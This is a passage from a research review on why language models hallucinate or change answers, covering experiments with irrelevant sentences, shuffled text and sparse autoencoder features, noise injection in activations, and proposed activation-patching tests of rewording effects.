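Blocking any two layers might disrupt the model, so the researchers repeated the test with random layers. The average probability of the answer suggested by the irrelevant sentence fell by 12.4 percentage points with the targeted layers blocked and by 4.5 with random ones blocked. In the opposite experiment, the probability of the prompt's answer fell by 8.4 points with the targeted layers and 5.7 with random ones, so general disruption may account for much of that effect.

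This error involves both noise and a stable mechanism. The sentence about Toyota has nothing to do with the film, so the change it causes is noise. But the process that turns "Toyota" and "language" into "Japanese" is regular and should produce the same kind of error in other prompts. A researcher who only resampled the same prompt would miss this mechanism, because they might get "Japanese" every time and conclude that the model has learned a falsehood about the film.

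The models tested were base models completing bare statements, and they got most of the facts wrong even without the extra sentence. A post-trained assistant might be less affected by a sentence about cars, especially if it had firmly learned the right answer.

### Scrambled text and random disturbances

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model as its input gradually loses meaning. They cut texts into blocks of 30, ten or fewer words, shuffled the blocks, and counted the active sparse autoencoder features in Pythia, a small language model. More features were active when the blocks were smaller. When they shuffled individual words, the ninth layer had an average of 81 more active features than with normal text.

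They conclude that the model draws on more of its own concepts when the input makes less sense, which may lead it to invent things. A simpler possible explanation is that the autoencoder, which they trained on activations from ordinary text, needs more features to describe the unusual activations that scrambled text produces. The feature count could then rise even if the model wasn't imposing more meaning on the text. Shuffling words also destroys the question, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone rewords it.

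A second experiment measured actual errors in a different model, Gemma 2B. The model summarised 1,006 articles, and an automatic checker scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful). The features active while the model read an article predicted about 27% of the variation in these scores. They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

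Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten features most closely associated with unfaithful summaries. Among the quarter of articles with the worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this improvement may have happened anyway, because if the model sampled its words at random, summaries chosen for their bad scores would tend to improve on a second attempt. Rewriting the same summaries with ten other features switched off would be a better comparison.

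Even if the effect is real, the features indicate only that a summary of the article is likely to be unfaithful, not which false claim it will contain. The summary might get a date wrong on one run and a name on the next.

A third approach adds random noise to the activations. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) did this in the later layers of Llama 2 7B Chat while it solved school maths problems. They used greedy decoding, so any change in the answer came from the added noise. Over ten runs per problem, the answers varied more on problems the model mostly got wrong.

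This resembles the effect of rounding differences, but the disturbance is much larger. Here too, a changed answer shows that the original had only weak support compared with the alternatives, but it doesn't show why the support was weak.

Liu and colleagues also compared this variation with the variation from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The two had a correlation of 0.58, so they partly overlapped. The true correlation is probably higher, because ten answers give only a rough measure of variation and random measurement error lowers a correlation.

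Combining noise with sampling made errors on maths problems easier to detect, raising the AUROC for this model from 0.72 to 0.76. On TriviaQA, the gains across five models ranged from almost nothing to about 0.02. They may be smaller because a quiz answer has only a few steps where a disturbance can change the result, while a maths solution has many.

### Rewordings and model size

These studies give several plausible reasons why a different wording might change an answer. It might make a name look less familiar, strengthen an irrelevant association or lead the model to begin its answer differently. But their main experiments mostly used one wording per question:

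| Study | Models tested | Comparison of rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Paths* | GPT-3.5, size undisclosed | No |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | Two models with 8 billion parameters | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT and GPT-4, sizes undisclosed | Only an added request to reason step by step |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 2 to 9 billion | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | No |
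| Cheng and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Yes, but only of the answers |
| Suresh and colleagues | Language models with 160 million and 2 billion | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 13 billion | No |

Cheng and colleagues repeated their test on Llama 3 8B with different phrasings of the prompts. The irrelevant sentence determined the answer in about 24% of cases, compared with 25% for the original phrasings. The effect therefore isn't limited to one set of phrasings, but the similar rates don't show that the same sentence produced the same error under both. The rate was also about 24% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so the larger model wasn't noticeably better at ignoring the sentence. They examined internal routes only in the smaller models.

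None of these are current commercial models, and the studies that included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 looked only at text. A newer model that reasons at length before answering may be able to reverse an early mistake, as Zhang and colleagues occasionally saw GPT-4 do. It may also have many more points where its answer could go a different way.

Researchers could test the effect of wording more directly by copying activations from one run to another. Suppose a model answers 1913 to "When did the Aldermere bridge open?" and 1931 to "The Aldermere bridge opened in which year?" They could run the first wording again but replace the activations for the bridge's name with those from the second. If the answer changed to 1931, the wording would have affected what the model retrieved about the bridge. If the answer changed only when they replaced the activations at the end of the question,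 the wording would have affected how the model used that information.

Researchers would also need to make equally large random changes to the same activations. If those changes produced 1931 just as often, the model probably gave the two dates nearly equal probability, and the second wording may not have helped it recall anything.
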